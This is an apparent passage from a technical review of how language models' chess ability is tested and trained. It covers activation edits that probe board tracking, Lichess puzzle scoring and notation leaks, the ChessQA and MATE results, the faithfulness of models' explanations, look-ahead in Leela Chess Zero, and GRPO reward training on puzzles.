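The edits should include some that make new moves legal, because a model can pass a deletion test partly by no longer moving the deleted piece. In the position from the section on legal moves, after 1. d4 Nf6 2. c4 e6 3. Nc3 Bb4, the knight on c3 is pinned and cannot move. Deleting the bishop on b4 from the encoded board would give the knight five legal squares: a4, b1, b5, d5 and e4. If the edited model starts giving those squares high probability, it must be using the bishop's absence to decide what a different piece can do. A random edit of the same size should not have this effect. Since UCI splits a move into two tokens, the experimenter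 would have to repeat the edit after the model has written `c3`.

The possible results would point to different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Edits work in the middle layers but not in the last | The model uses its board, and probes on the last layer came too late to show it |
| Edits fail at every layer, although probes can read the board | The board is a by-product, at least in the form that the probes read |
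| Edits work after ordinary openings but fail after random ones | The model uses its board in familiar positions and relies on something else in unfamiliar ones |

Testing every layer is important because the right layer to intervene on varies between models. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a 28-layer language model trained by reinforcement learning, using 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. Replacing the activations for one board with those for the other switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 pairs at layer 25, compared with 10 without the replacement. The replacement had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21. But it copied everything at the token position where the model gives its answer, which by layer 25 may have included a move the model had already chosen. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the model was still using the board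 at that layer.

A second stage would use the positions in which the illegal-move attack succeeded. If the board encoded in the model's middle layers is wrong in one of these positions, the experimenter can correct it and see whether the model switches to a legal move. If the encoded board is already right, the error comes from how the model applies the rules, and better tracking would not have prevented the illegal move.

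## Using tactical puzzles and diagnosing wrong answers

A model can track the position of every piece correctly and still choose a bad move. Tactical puzzles test move choice, using positions with one clearly best move, which usually wins material or leads to checkmate. A puzzle accepts only that move, while a legality test accepts any of the about 30 legal moves in an average position, so models that almost never break the rules can still get very different puzzle scores.

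As with legal moves, the abilities a puzzle tests depend on the prompt. A puzzle given in FEN supplies the current board, so the model has to read it and work out future positions. If the prompt is a list of moves, the model also has to track the game up to that point. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct received the PGN of each game and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. A model that had lost track of the pieces could hardly find the only good move that often, so this is better evidence of tracking than the model's high share of legal moves.

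A wrong answer to a puzzle given as a move list is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost track of the board or missed the tactic. Giving it the same puzzle in FEN helps to show which happened.

### What a Lichess puzzle contains

Most puzzle tests use the public Lichess database, which held 6,057,356 puzzles in July 2026. Lichess found them by searching 600 million analysed games and checking interesting positions with Stockfish. At each of the solver's turns, any move other than the listed one would considerably worsen the solver's position. The exception is mate in one, where several moves may give checkmate and any of them is accepted.

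One entry consists of this FEN, followed by the moves `e8d7 a2e6 d7d8 f7f8`:

`q3k1nr/1pp1nQpp/3p4/1P2p3/4P3/B1PP1b2/B5PP/5K2 b k - 0 17`

The FEN describes the board one ply before the puzzle starts. Black's king first moves to d7, and the solver then plays White from this position:

`q5nr/1ppknQpp/3p4/1P2p3/4P3/B1PP1b2/B5PP/5K2 w - - 1 18`

White's bishop gives check on e6, Black's king has to go to d8, and White's queen gives mate on f8. If an experimenter sends the stored FEN without applying the first move, `e8d7`, the prompt asks for a move by the wrong side. Sending the stored FEN together with `e8d7` is a valid variant that also tests whether the model can apply one move.

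Lichess rates each puzzle by treating every attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle. The puzzle above is rated 1760. The rating measures how hard a puzzle is for people, which may differ from how hard it is for a language model.

Puzzles with longer solutions tend to be harder, so an experimenter studying length has to control for difficulty rating. The 559 test puzzles of Lesort and colleagues are spread evenly over the ratings within each length, but all the one-move and two-move puzzles are rated below 2000 and all the longer ones 2000 or above. If a model does worse on the longer puzzles, the experimenter cannot tell whether length or general difficulty was the cause.

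### Scoring a whole line

The strictest common score counts a puzzle as solved only if the model finds every move the solver has to make. If a model finds each move with probability $q$, independently, it solves a puzzle of $k$ moves with probability $q^k$. At 50% accuracy per move, it solves only

$$0.5^3 = 12.5\%$$

of three-move puzzles. The last row of the table uses the counts in Lichess' *Puzzle Themes*.

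| Accuracy per move | One move | Two moves | Three moves | Four moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51.2% | 41.0% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.3% | 85.7% | 81.5% |
| Share of Lichess puzzles | 14% | 52% | 26% | 8% (four or more) |

With this mix of lengths, a model that found half of the moves would solve about 24% of the puzzles. Real scores may be higher, because a model that finds the first move for the right reason will often find the rest too. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports accuracy on both whole puzzles and single positions, so readers can distinguish a model that rarely finds good moves from one that finds most of them but seldom completes a line.

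The experimenter can ask for one move at a time, playing the opponent's reply after each correct answer and giving the model the new position, or ask for the whole line at once. Asking for the whole line comes closer to testing state tracking, because the model has to keep track of how each move changes the board.

Writing a whole line without mistakes is much harder than writing only the first move, even for a strong player. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) tested Queen, a model that writes out the line it expects. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, the first move was free of mistakes 91.6% of the time, but the whole line was free of mistakes only 68.8% of the time. The gap was wider on 1,000 ordinary positions, with 97.1% for the first move and 66.6% for the whole line.

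These scores are not evidence that a language model can read a board from text, because Queen contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that reads the position for it, as Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) explains. Queen has an Elo of 2697, but without the engine network, the language model has an Elo of 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

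A mate-in-one puzzle may have several solutions, so a scoring script that requires an exact match with the stored solution will reject some correct answers. The script should instead play the model's move on a board and accept any checkmate.

### Choosing between two moves

The task is easier in MATE, a dataset of about a million Lichess positions, because the model only has to choose the better of two moves. Random guessing would score 50%. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed*, selected pairs of moves whose Stockfish scores differ by more than a set threshold. The model receives the position in FEN and the moves in UCI, so it doesn't have to track a game or work out which moves are legal.

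Hwang and colleagues paired their FEN prediction test with a task taken from MATE. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how many of the base models' answers were usable, assuming that every usable answer was a guess.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Base | Usable answers from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.7% | 35.8% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0% | 42.7% | 85% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 52.4% | 12.7% | 25% |

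The base models probably scored below 50% because many of their answers were unusable, as noted earlier for Llama3.1-8B. Even a model that always picked the first move would be right about half the time if the better move was equally likely to come first or second. The instruction-tuned models did about as well as guessing. If the test had 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three points, and only the 53.7% score would be distinguishable from chance.

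Hwang and colleagues take the results as evidence that the models cannot recognise elementary tactics. MATE is a poor test of that, because most of its positions offer no immediate tactic and call for a long-term plan. Much larger models also scored close to 50% when Wang and colleagues gave them the moves without comment. The table shows these larger models' scores when the prompt also described the plan behind each move, the moves likely to follow, or both.

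| Model | Moves only | With plan | With likely moves | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 52.8% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.6% | 54.9% | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| o1-preview | 56.4% | 65.4% | 77.2% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on MATE | 63.5% | 89.7% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

A score near 50% on MATE cannot distinguish a model that misreads the board from one that reads it correctly but can't judge which move is better.

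The high scores also need careful interpretation, because Stockfish generated the likely moves and the prompt describes the position they lead to, so the engine has already done the calculation. A fine-tuned model may also learn which phrases tend to accompany the better move. Only the version without explanations tests what the model can work out from the board, and even the fine-tuned Llama scored only 63.5% on it.

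### A checkmate given away by its notation

Hwang and colleagues print a puzzle in which White, to move, can give mate in one. The FEN is `r4r1k/8/bp3nQp/p2P4/3P1q1P/P1N2N2/1P3P2/1K4R1 w - - 1 26`, which describes this board:

```
r . . . . r . k
. . . . . . . .
b p . . . n Q p
p . . P . . . .
. . . P . q . P
P . N . . N . .
. P . . . P . .
. K . . . . R .
```

The answer is `Qg7#`. The queen moves next to the king and covers its two escape squares, g8 and h7. The king cannot capture the queen because the rook on g1 protects it, and no other black piece can reach g7. The rook's path to g7 opens only when the queen leaves g6, so a solver has to picture the board after the move.

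The prompt also listed all 44 legal moves in SAN, where `#` marks checkmate. Only one move had that sign, so a model could find the answer without using the board position.

After reward training, Qwen2.5-3B chose `Qg7#`, but its reasoning placed Black's king in the centre instead of the corner and described the mating move as risky. The correct answer is therefore very weak evidence that the model had read the position. It also does not prove that the model relied on the `#`, which marks checkmate, since it could have picked the move for some other reason.

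The leak also affects longer puzzles. About 30% of Lichess puzzles end in checkmate, and if the model receives a new list of legal moves at each turn, the last list always marks the mating move. A model that finds each move half the time on its own would solve 25% of mate-in-two puzzles without this help and 50% with it. The list also marks checks with `+` and captures with `x`, and many solutions begin with a check or a capture.

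UCI has none of these signs, which is one reason Wen and colleagues chose it for ChessQA. Hwang and colleagues found that their models learned much less from puzzles in UCI than in SAN, and suggest this is because the models had seen more SAN in their original training. The missing signs could also explain the difference. Adding a third condition, SAN without `+` and `#`, would help separate the two explanations.

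Experimenters who need SAN should remove the check and mate signs from the list. They can also report the score of a simple program that plays the move marked `#` if there is one and otherwise picks at random. Any model that understands the position should score much higher than this program.

### Sorting wrong answers

Puzzle accuracy alone doesn't indicate what went wrong. An experimenter can sort most errors into four kinds by asking follow-up questions, each in a new conversation:

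1. Set aside answers that contain no readable move.
2. Ask the model to list the pieces and their squares. If it misplaces a piece that matters to its answer or to the solution, it may have **misread the board**.
3. Check whether the move is legal. If it is illegal and the piece list was correct, the model probably misapplied the rules, so the error counts as an **illegal move**.
4. If the move is legal, ask how the opponent would respond, and compare the answer with an engine's. If the model overlooks the reply that refutes its move, the error is a **missed reply**.
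5. If the model expects the right reply but still prefers its move, the error is **wrong judgement**.

These are possible wrong answers to the mate in one:

| Answer | What the follow-up reveals | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| `Kc1` | The model lists no piece on f4 | Misread board |
| `Kc1` | It lists Black's queen on f4 but does not notice that it attacks c1 | Illegal move |
| `Qh7+` | It does not notice that the king or knight can capture the queen | Missed reply |
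| `Qxf6+` | It expects `Rxf6`, which loses the queen for a knight, but thinks White is winning | Wrong judgement |

The first step matters because an unfinished answer can be scored as a failure at chess. After an audit in October 2026, Epoch AI changed its Chess Puzzles benchmark so that the model submits its move with a tool, is told how many tokens it has left, and gets a reminder if it stops without submitting.

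The follow-up answers may differ from what the model assumed when it chose its move, so the sorting needs to be verified. The experimenter can do this by repeating the puzzle with one kind of help at a time: a list of the pieces, a list of legal moves without check or mate signs, or the opponent's best reply to the wrong move. If the piece list alone corrects the answer in most repetitions, misreading the board was probably the cause. The experimenter should also repeat the puzzle without help, because a model that samples its answers may get it right the second time by chance.

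Wen and colleagues found four kinds of error when they read GPT-5's wrong answers in ChessQA. The first two were misreading the board and making mistakes about legality. In the third, the analysis was sound but the final move was wrong, for example because GPT-5 overlooked the advantage of promoting a pawn to a piece other than a queen. In the fourth, it wrongly concluded that no answer existed. The last two would be hard to identify from the final answer alone.

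### From rules to tactics in ChessQA

ChessQA can narrow down the cause of errors across a whole model, because its categories go from basic rules to calculation and judgement:

| Category | Items | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List pieces, find legal moves and update the board |
| Motifs | 600 | Find patterns such as pins, forks and discovered checks |
| Short Tactics | 900 | Find the first move of a puzzle |
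| Position Judgment | 500 | Choose the engine's evaluation from five options |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose the comment that fits a move |

A fork is an attack on two or more pieces at once, and a discovered check occurs when a piece moves away and opens a line to the king. Some Motifs questions only require reading the board, while others ask which move would create the pattern. A model that finds forks but fails the puzzles can evidently read much of the board, so it is more likely to be struggling with calculation. If a model already fails the Structural questions, its later errors don't show whether it can calculate, because a misread board could explain them all.

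Short Tactics was the hardest category, with an average score of 17.4% over 23 runs. Wen and colleagues use puzzles with solutions shorter than six ply and score only the first move, so the results would be lower if the whole line had to be correct.

GPT-5 with thinking scored 97% on Structural but only 40% on Position Judgment, where guessing gives 20%. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) later tested this model and newer ones by the same method as Short Tactics. The first four columns cover 100 puzzles each, and the fifth covers 500 puzzles on 20 tactical themes.

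| Model | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert | By theme | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 84% | 54% | 31% | 85.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 86% | 70% | 44% | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65% | 59% | 34% | 19% | 38.0% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 31% | 29% | 19% | 31.0% | 30.1% |

If GPT-5 did about as well on tactics in the original test, its overall ChessQA score of 79.3% implies it got at least 70% on Motifs. It could therefore read boards, recognise patterns and solve easy puzzles, but it failed more than two-thirds of the expert ones. Missed replies and wrong judgement explain those failures better than a general inability to read the board does. Misreading still plays some part, since GPT-5 improved when Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces.

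GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same overall score, but Gemini did better on the hardest puzzles and used about a quarter as many tokens. Its lead on the hardest puzzles doesn't show in the overall score because 500 of the 900 puzzles are in the theme set, where GPT-5 did better.

### Whether explanations match the moves

Reading the model's explanation would be a quicker way to diagnose an error if the explanation reflected how the model chose its move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether explanations do this, using 200 Lichess endgame puzzles. Models chose a move and explained it, and a program removed every explicit mention of moves from the explanation. A second model, the decoder, then had to name the move from the position and the edited explanation.

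When GPT-4.1-mini decoded its own explanations, it recovered the move it had chosen 38–40% of the time and gave the correct solution only 6–9% of the time. The 38–40% figure doesn't establish that the explanations match the moves, because GPT-4.1-mini might choose the same move whenever it sees the same position, with or without an explanation.

Other decoders provide a better comparison. In a subset of 50 puzzles, they recovered GPT-4.1-mini's moves at these rates:

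| What the decoder received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and edited explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The edited explanations helped so little that the difference could be chance. The full explanations helped mainly because they named the move. Much of the remaining text apparently fit several different moves, although the decoders were so weak at chess that they may have missed useful clues.

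Familiar chess terms were not a reliable sign of good reasoning either. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini's moves were much easier to recover when the explanation mentioned an expected idea, such as promotion (54.8%, compared with 25.9% otherwise), but they were correct only slightly more often (14.0%, compared with 11.1%).

Explanations can still influence which move a model chooses. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B assign a probability to every legal move, with and without an explanation in the prompt. When the prompt included short explanations taken from other puzzles, the correct move was among the model's top three 16 percentage points less often, and with longer calculations the drop was 18 points. A model that writes a false statement about the board may therefore be misled by it later, even if it read the position correctly at first.

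GPT-4.1-mini gave the correct move in only about 8% of cases, and only about half of its moves were legal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about explanations from models that solve most puzzles. For any model, though, repeating the test with added help is a safer way to sort errors than relying on the explanation alone.

### Look-ahead inside chess networks

A network can solve puzzles without writing anything. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes a transformer with 270 million parameters that solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the complete line was correct. It learned from 15.3 billion examples to predict Stockfish's estimate of each legal move's chance of winning. It scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, with no program searching through continuations. Only 1.33% of the puzzle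 positions appeared in its training data, so memorised positions cannot explain the result.

Even a version with 9 million parameters solved 88.9% of the puzzles. A program gives these networks the current position and a list of legal moves, then the new position after each reply. Their scores therefore show that a transformer can learn tactics from board positions, but not that it can track a game.

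A network that solves puzzles without a search program may still consider future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied this in Leela Chess Zero, using only the network that proposes moves (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). This network has a separate set of activations for each square. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

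Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's top move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing its activations for one square with those from the altered board.

Replacing the layer 10 activations for the destination square of the solver's second move would, on average, reduce a 50% probability of the correct first move to about 13%. Replacing the activations for other squares had a much smaller effect, except for the changed square and the first move's destination. A probe could also predict the solver's second move with 92% accuracy before the first had been played.

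This is good evidence of look-ahead in the puzzles they chose, but look-ahead was especially likely in those puzzles. In 83% of them, the opponent captured on the square the solver had just moved to, and the effects were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that look-ahead varied greatly between positions, and that the same network could process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play.

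A network may find the solution internally and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

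With 15 layers to check, some layers could produce the correct move by luck. But Leela still had the correct move just before the last step of the final layer in 63.4% of these puzzles, and the tests from Jenner and colleagues showed similar signs of look-ahead in them. Sandmann and colleagues then changed the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela's choice of move. This restored the correct move in 71.7% of a separate set of 8,648 such puzzles. It also raised accuracy on 10,000 general puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, although Leela failed some that it had solved before.

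A network that plays a wrong move may therefore have calculated the right one and then rejected it. The sorting procedure would misclassify such an error as wrong judgement. Whether language models do this in chess is an open question. Researchers with access to a model's activations could look for the correct move in its earlier layers on puzzles it fails.

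## Rewarding good moves in models that fail the diagnostics

Chess puzzles suit reward training because a program can check the answers, and this kind of training had already raised language models' scores in mathematics. Hwang and colleagues tried it on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, which had all scored zero on FEN prediction and no better than chance at choosing between two moves. The best runs stopped improving when they were solving 25–30% of test puzzles. Hwang and colleagues suggest that reward training amplifies the knowledge a model already has but cannot give it an understanding of the rules that it lacks.

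### The training task

Hwang and colleagues made 19,200 training examples from Lichess puzzles rated from 200 to 2800, splitting each solution into positions and pairing each position with its best move. The prompt contained the position in FEN, all the legal moves in SAN and a short reminder of how the pieces move, so the model never had to follow a game or work out which moves were legal. They asked the model to compare candidate moves and consider the opponent's likely replies before answering.

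Training lasted 150 steps with 128 positions per step, so each position came up once. The model wrote eight answers to each, or about 154,000 in total. One run took about 14 hours on four A100 graphics processors. The test used 10,000 other puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the model found the whole line of moves.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used it to train a language model on mathematics. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that cost by comparing several answers to the same prompt:

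1. The model writes $G$ answers.
2. A program gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

In symbols, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

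Suppose one of eight answers is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so if the model falsely wrote that Black's king was in the centre and then happened to choose the right move, training would reinforce both.

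GRPO also limits how far one update can change the model and penalises it for drifting too far from the original.

### Why all-or-nothing reward can stall

The simplest reward is 1 for the best move and 0 for anything else. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about chess from that position. *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

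If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently, the chance that a group is all right or all wrong is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain. An average position has about 30 legal moves, so a model that guesses from the list is right about once in 30 attempts. It fails all eight with probability $(29/30)^8$, or about 76%. The table shows how this changes with the success rate and the number of answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

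| Chance that one answer is right | Groups of 8 with no contrast | Groups of 64 with no contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 120 | 94% | 59% |
| 1 in 30 | 76% | 11% |
| 1 in 4 | 10% | Almost none |
| 1 in 2 | 0.8% | Almost none |
| 9 in 10 | 43% | 0.1% |

At a success rate of 1 in 30, about 30 of the 128 positions in each step would still get at least one right answer. Training does not stop completely, but most of the right answers are lucky guesses, and the reasoning that precedes them is no better than the reasoning that precedes wrong answers.

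Unusable answers lower the success rate further. In the test with two candidate moves, only about a quarter of the answers from the base version of Llama3.1-8B seemed usable. If the same fraction was usable here, the model would have found the best move about once in 120 attempts and learned nothing about chess from 94% of positions.

All-or-nothing reward failed completely for Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, but Qwen2.5-7B learned from it. Format alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two Qwen models, since most of both models' answers seemed usable in the earlier test.

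Hwang and colleagues also gave small rewards of 0.1 for the correct format and 0.1 for writing in English. If all eight moves are wrong and one answer also breaks the format, seven answers get a reward of 0.2 and the other gets 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small difference. The badly formatted answer has an advantage of −2.65 and the rest 0.38, as large as in the earlier example. The model can therefore still learn formatting, but not chess, from a group of wrong moves.

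In practice, this did not keep the text coherent. Hwang and colleagues print one answer from Llama3.1-8B after all-or-nothing training, and it consists of hundreds of mostly unrelated words. They trained with a small entropy term, which normally encourages varied output. It may have pushed the model towards random text when the rewards gave it little direction.

### Rewarding a move by its chance of winning

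As an alternative, Hwang and colleagues used a graded reward equal to the chance of winning after each move, as estimated by the 270-million-parameter chess network described in the previous section. A move with an estimated 67% chance of winning earns a reward of 0.67.

Two wrong moves now usually earn different rewards, so the model can learn from a group in which every answer is wrong. If six moves leave a 40% chance of winning and two leave a 60% chance, the better two have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Over many positions, training can first discourage terrible moves and then mediocre ones, without the model first having to find the best move by luck.

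Dividing by the standard deviation gives chances of 49% and 51% the same advantages as chances of 40% and 60%. A difference too small to matter, or an error in the network's estimate, can therefore count as much as a blunder. Puzzles limit this problem because their best move is clearly better than the rest, but only if at least one of the eight answers is that move.

They also tried rewarding a move by its rank among the legal moves. Qwen2.5-7B learned faster from ranks at first, while Llama3.1-8B did better with winning chances throughout training. Both models ended up with similar scores under either reward. (The published formula gives the best move 0 and the worst 1, presumably because the ranks are numbered the wrong way round.)

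### The plateau at 25–30%

Graded reward generally did better than all-or-nothing reward, and it also beat supervised fine-tuning on the best moves. Hwang and colleagues take the second result as evidence that reasoning before answering helps. But the models with graded reward also received an estimate for every move they tried, including bad ones, while the fine-tuned models saw only the best moves, and this difference could also explain the result.

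All the models levelled off at solving around 25–30% of the puzzles, whereas picking moves at random from the list would solve about 0.5%. If the test puzzles had the same mix of lengths as the Lichess database, the trained models found slightly more than half of the individual moves.

It is still well below the 60–80% that Hwang and colleagues give for human experts. They also cite a score of 66.5% for models with an Elo of 1800. These are almost certainly language models too, because GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct got the same score on these puzzles from game records, as the previous section described. The plateau is therefore not a general limit on what language models can do in chess.

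Hwang and colleagues got consistently better results from reward training when they started with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B instead of the base version, so the base-model results are not the best that reward training can achieve with these model families. They used base models for most experiments because earlier work on reasoning had done so.

To test whether the models lacked good reasoning habits, the researchers collected OpenAI o3's solutions to 1,000 puzzles and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on them before reward training. The answers became much more thorough, but Qwen2.5-7B reached a similar plateau and Llama3.1-8B did worse than without the fine-tuning.

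That result is evidence against the idea that these models knew enough chess and only needed to be shown how to reason. It is weaker evidence that reasoning examples cannot help, because the training set had only 979 examples, repeated ten times, and used OpenAI's summaries of o3's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. Those summaries may leave out the steps in which o3 worked out where the pieces were.

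### The list of legal moves and the notation

Hwang and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B with different prompts, always with graded reward:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| No list of legal moves | No meaningful learning |
| Moves in UCI instead of SAN | Much worse learning |
| Game record in PGN instead of a FEN | Similar performance |
| Both PGN and FEN | Similar performance |

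They interpret the models' failure without the list of legal moves as further evidence that the models know little chess. That is plausible, because a model that knew the rules could have worked out the legal moves from the FEN. But removing the list also makes the task much harder to learn by trial and error. If only one answer in ten were legal, and the model chose among legal moves at random, it would find the best move about once in 300 attempts, compared with once in 30 if every answer were legal.

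The models learned less well with UCI, perhaps because they were unfamiliar with it or because, as the previous section explained, it lacks the SAN signs that give away part of the answer.

The similar results with PGN and FEN are surprising because a PGN game record contains no board. A model that relied on the position should have done worse with PGN unless it could reconstruct the board from the moves, and the untrained models had shown no sign that they could. More likely, the models made little use of the position in either notation and relied mostly on the legal moves, their `+`, `#` and `x` signs, and general habits such as preferring captures.

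This supports the view that the models had a poor grasp of the board. It also means part of the 25–30% may not reflect any understanding of the position. An experimenter could check by training a model on the list alone, without a FEN or game record. If that model also solved about a quarter of the puzzles, the plateau would be roughly the best score a model can get from the list.

### The argument that reward training only amplifies knowledge

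Hwang and colleagues' explanation of the plateau has four parts:

1. The models fail at FEN prediction and at choosing between two moves.
2. They therefore lack an adequate internal model of the rules and of basic tactics.
3. Reward training makes a model use its existing knowledge better but does not give it new foundations.
4. Rewarding good moves therefore cannot make these models strong players, and the knowledge has to come from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

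In their summary, they describe a deficit that reward training alone "may not be able to fully overcome", and elsewhere they call the explanation a hypothesis. In their closing sentence, they more firmly call reward training alone "insufficient".

The first part is a measured result for the models before training. The results don't fully support the second part, since a zero on FEN prediction may partly reflect trouble writing FEN, and the task with two moves mostly tests long-term judgement.

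A model can also play well without being able to write a FEN. The network that supplied the graded rewards solves almost all of the puzzles, but it can only score moves, so it would fail any test that required writing out a position. Failing FEN prediction is more worrying, though, in a model that can write other things.

### Whether reward training can teach something new

*DeepSeekMath* supports the third part. Reward training raised the share of problems for which the most common of the model's $K$ answers was right, but not the share for which at least one of the $K$ was right. The model gave right answers more often on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it did not become able to solve more problems. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that this may be because the questions came from the model's earlier fine-tuning and the sampling method was simple.

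This measure would be nearly useless for single moves in Hwang and colleagues' experiment. The prompt lists the legal moves, so a model that guessed at random 128 times would find the best of 30 moves at least once in about 99% of positions. The model lacks a way to tell which move is right, so the question is whether rewards can teach it to connect positions with moves.

Other experiments show that rewards can teach behaviour that a model almost never produced before. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce one film quotation. With all-or-nothing reward, a model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Clay and colleagues also used a graded reward based on how many edits would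 turn the output into the quotation, and conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that initially had almost no probability.

That contradicts the third part as a general rule, but producing one sentence is far easier than learning to read any chess position. Clay and colleagues' graded reward also measured the target itself, so every corrected word brought the model closer to it. A chess reward based on the chance of winning doesn't measure whether the model tracks the board correctly. A model can earn more reward by learning to prefer captures, even if it still puts pieces on the wrong squares. An experimenter applying their method to board tracking would reward the model for the number of squares it gets right.

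### What training did to the models' grasp of the board

Hwang and colleagues ran both diagnostic tests only on the original models, so their results don't show whether reward training improved FEN prediction. A rise in the score from 0% to 20% would have been evidence against the claim that rewards cannot supply knowledge of the rules. If the score had stayed at zero while puzzle accuracy rose to 30%, the models would have learned to solve puzzles without getting better at writing out the board.

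The models' answers after training suggest the second possibility. In one position, White's queen on e5 could take an undefended rook on d4. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with graded reward, instead took a pawn on d5, where a black pawn could recapture the queen. Its reasoning mentioned "two queens", but the board had only one. In another position, the version first trained on o3's solutions predicted that White's queen would capture on g2, which it could not reach in one move from h5.

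These are single examples, and Hwang and colleagues may have chosen them to illustrate mistakes. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), by contrast, measured a chess model before and after reward training. The model's accuracy also reached a plateau, but the training reduced illegal moves and stopped it from claiming checkmates that weren't there. A model can therefore get somewhat better at handling the rules even when the quality of its moves stalls.

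### Short runs and small models

Each run lasted only 150 steps. Experiments on other tasks show that a model can make almost no progress in reward training for much longer than that and then improve suddenly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on tasks it had never solved, using a program that checks each answer with test cases. It first rewarded the model for each test passed, which helped until progress levelled off after about 100 steps. It then rewarded the model only for passing every test. For about 450 more steps the model solved less than 1% of the tasks, and then it discovered the key strategy.

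*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such delays for many-step problems. Until the model can reliably complete a longer chain of reasoning, its few rewards come mostly from lucky guesses, which give no useful training signal. Meanwhile, training on shorter problems can improve the skills that the longer ones need.

The delays in other tasks are a good reason to think that the all-or-nothing runs for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B might eventually have succeeded. They are weaker evidence about the plateau with graded reward, because the models trained that way had already improved substantially before they slowed down. A longer run might still have helped, particularly with new positions, but the delays don't establish that it would.

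The three models were also small and dated from 2024. Larger models have since done well on tests of board tracking, as earlier sections showed, so the first part of the argument does not apply to them. Hwang and colleagues tested no model that passed FEN prediction, so they could not check whether one would have exceeded 30%.

### Weak tracking and weak play may have the same cause

Even if the models lacked a usable representation of the board, that may not be why they stopped improving. Hwang and colleagues suggest that pretraining contained little chess. A model that has seen little chess will probably be bad at tracking the board, recognising tactics and judging positions. Fixing its board tracking might leave the other two problems in place.

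Comparing the models can't distinguish between these explanations, because every model scored zero on FEN prediction. If some had scored 20% and others 60%, the experimenters could at least have checked whether the models that tracked the board better also gained more from reward training.

The experiments show that, under this training recipe, rewarding good moves taught three small models to solve many more puzzles than guessing would, but left them far below expert level. Graded reward worked better than all-or-nothing reward, training on a thousand of o3's solutions didn't raise the plateau, and the list of legal moves was essential. It is still a hypothesis that the models plateaued because they didn't track the board, and that reward training could never have taught them to.

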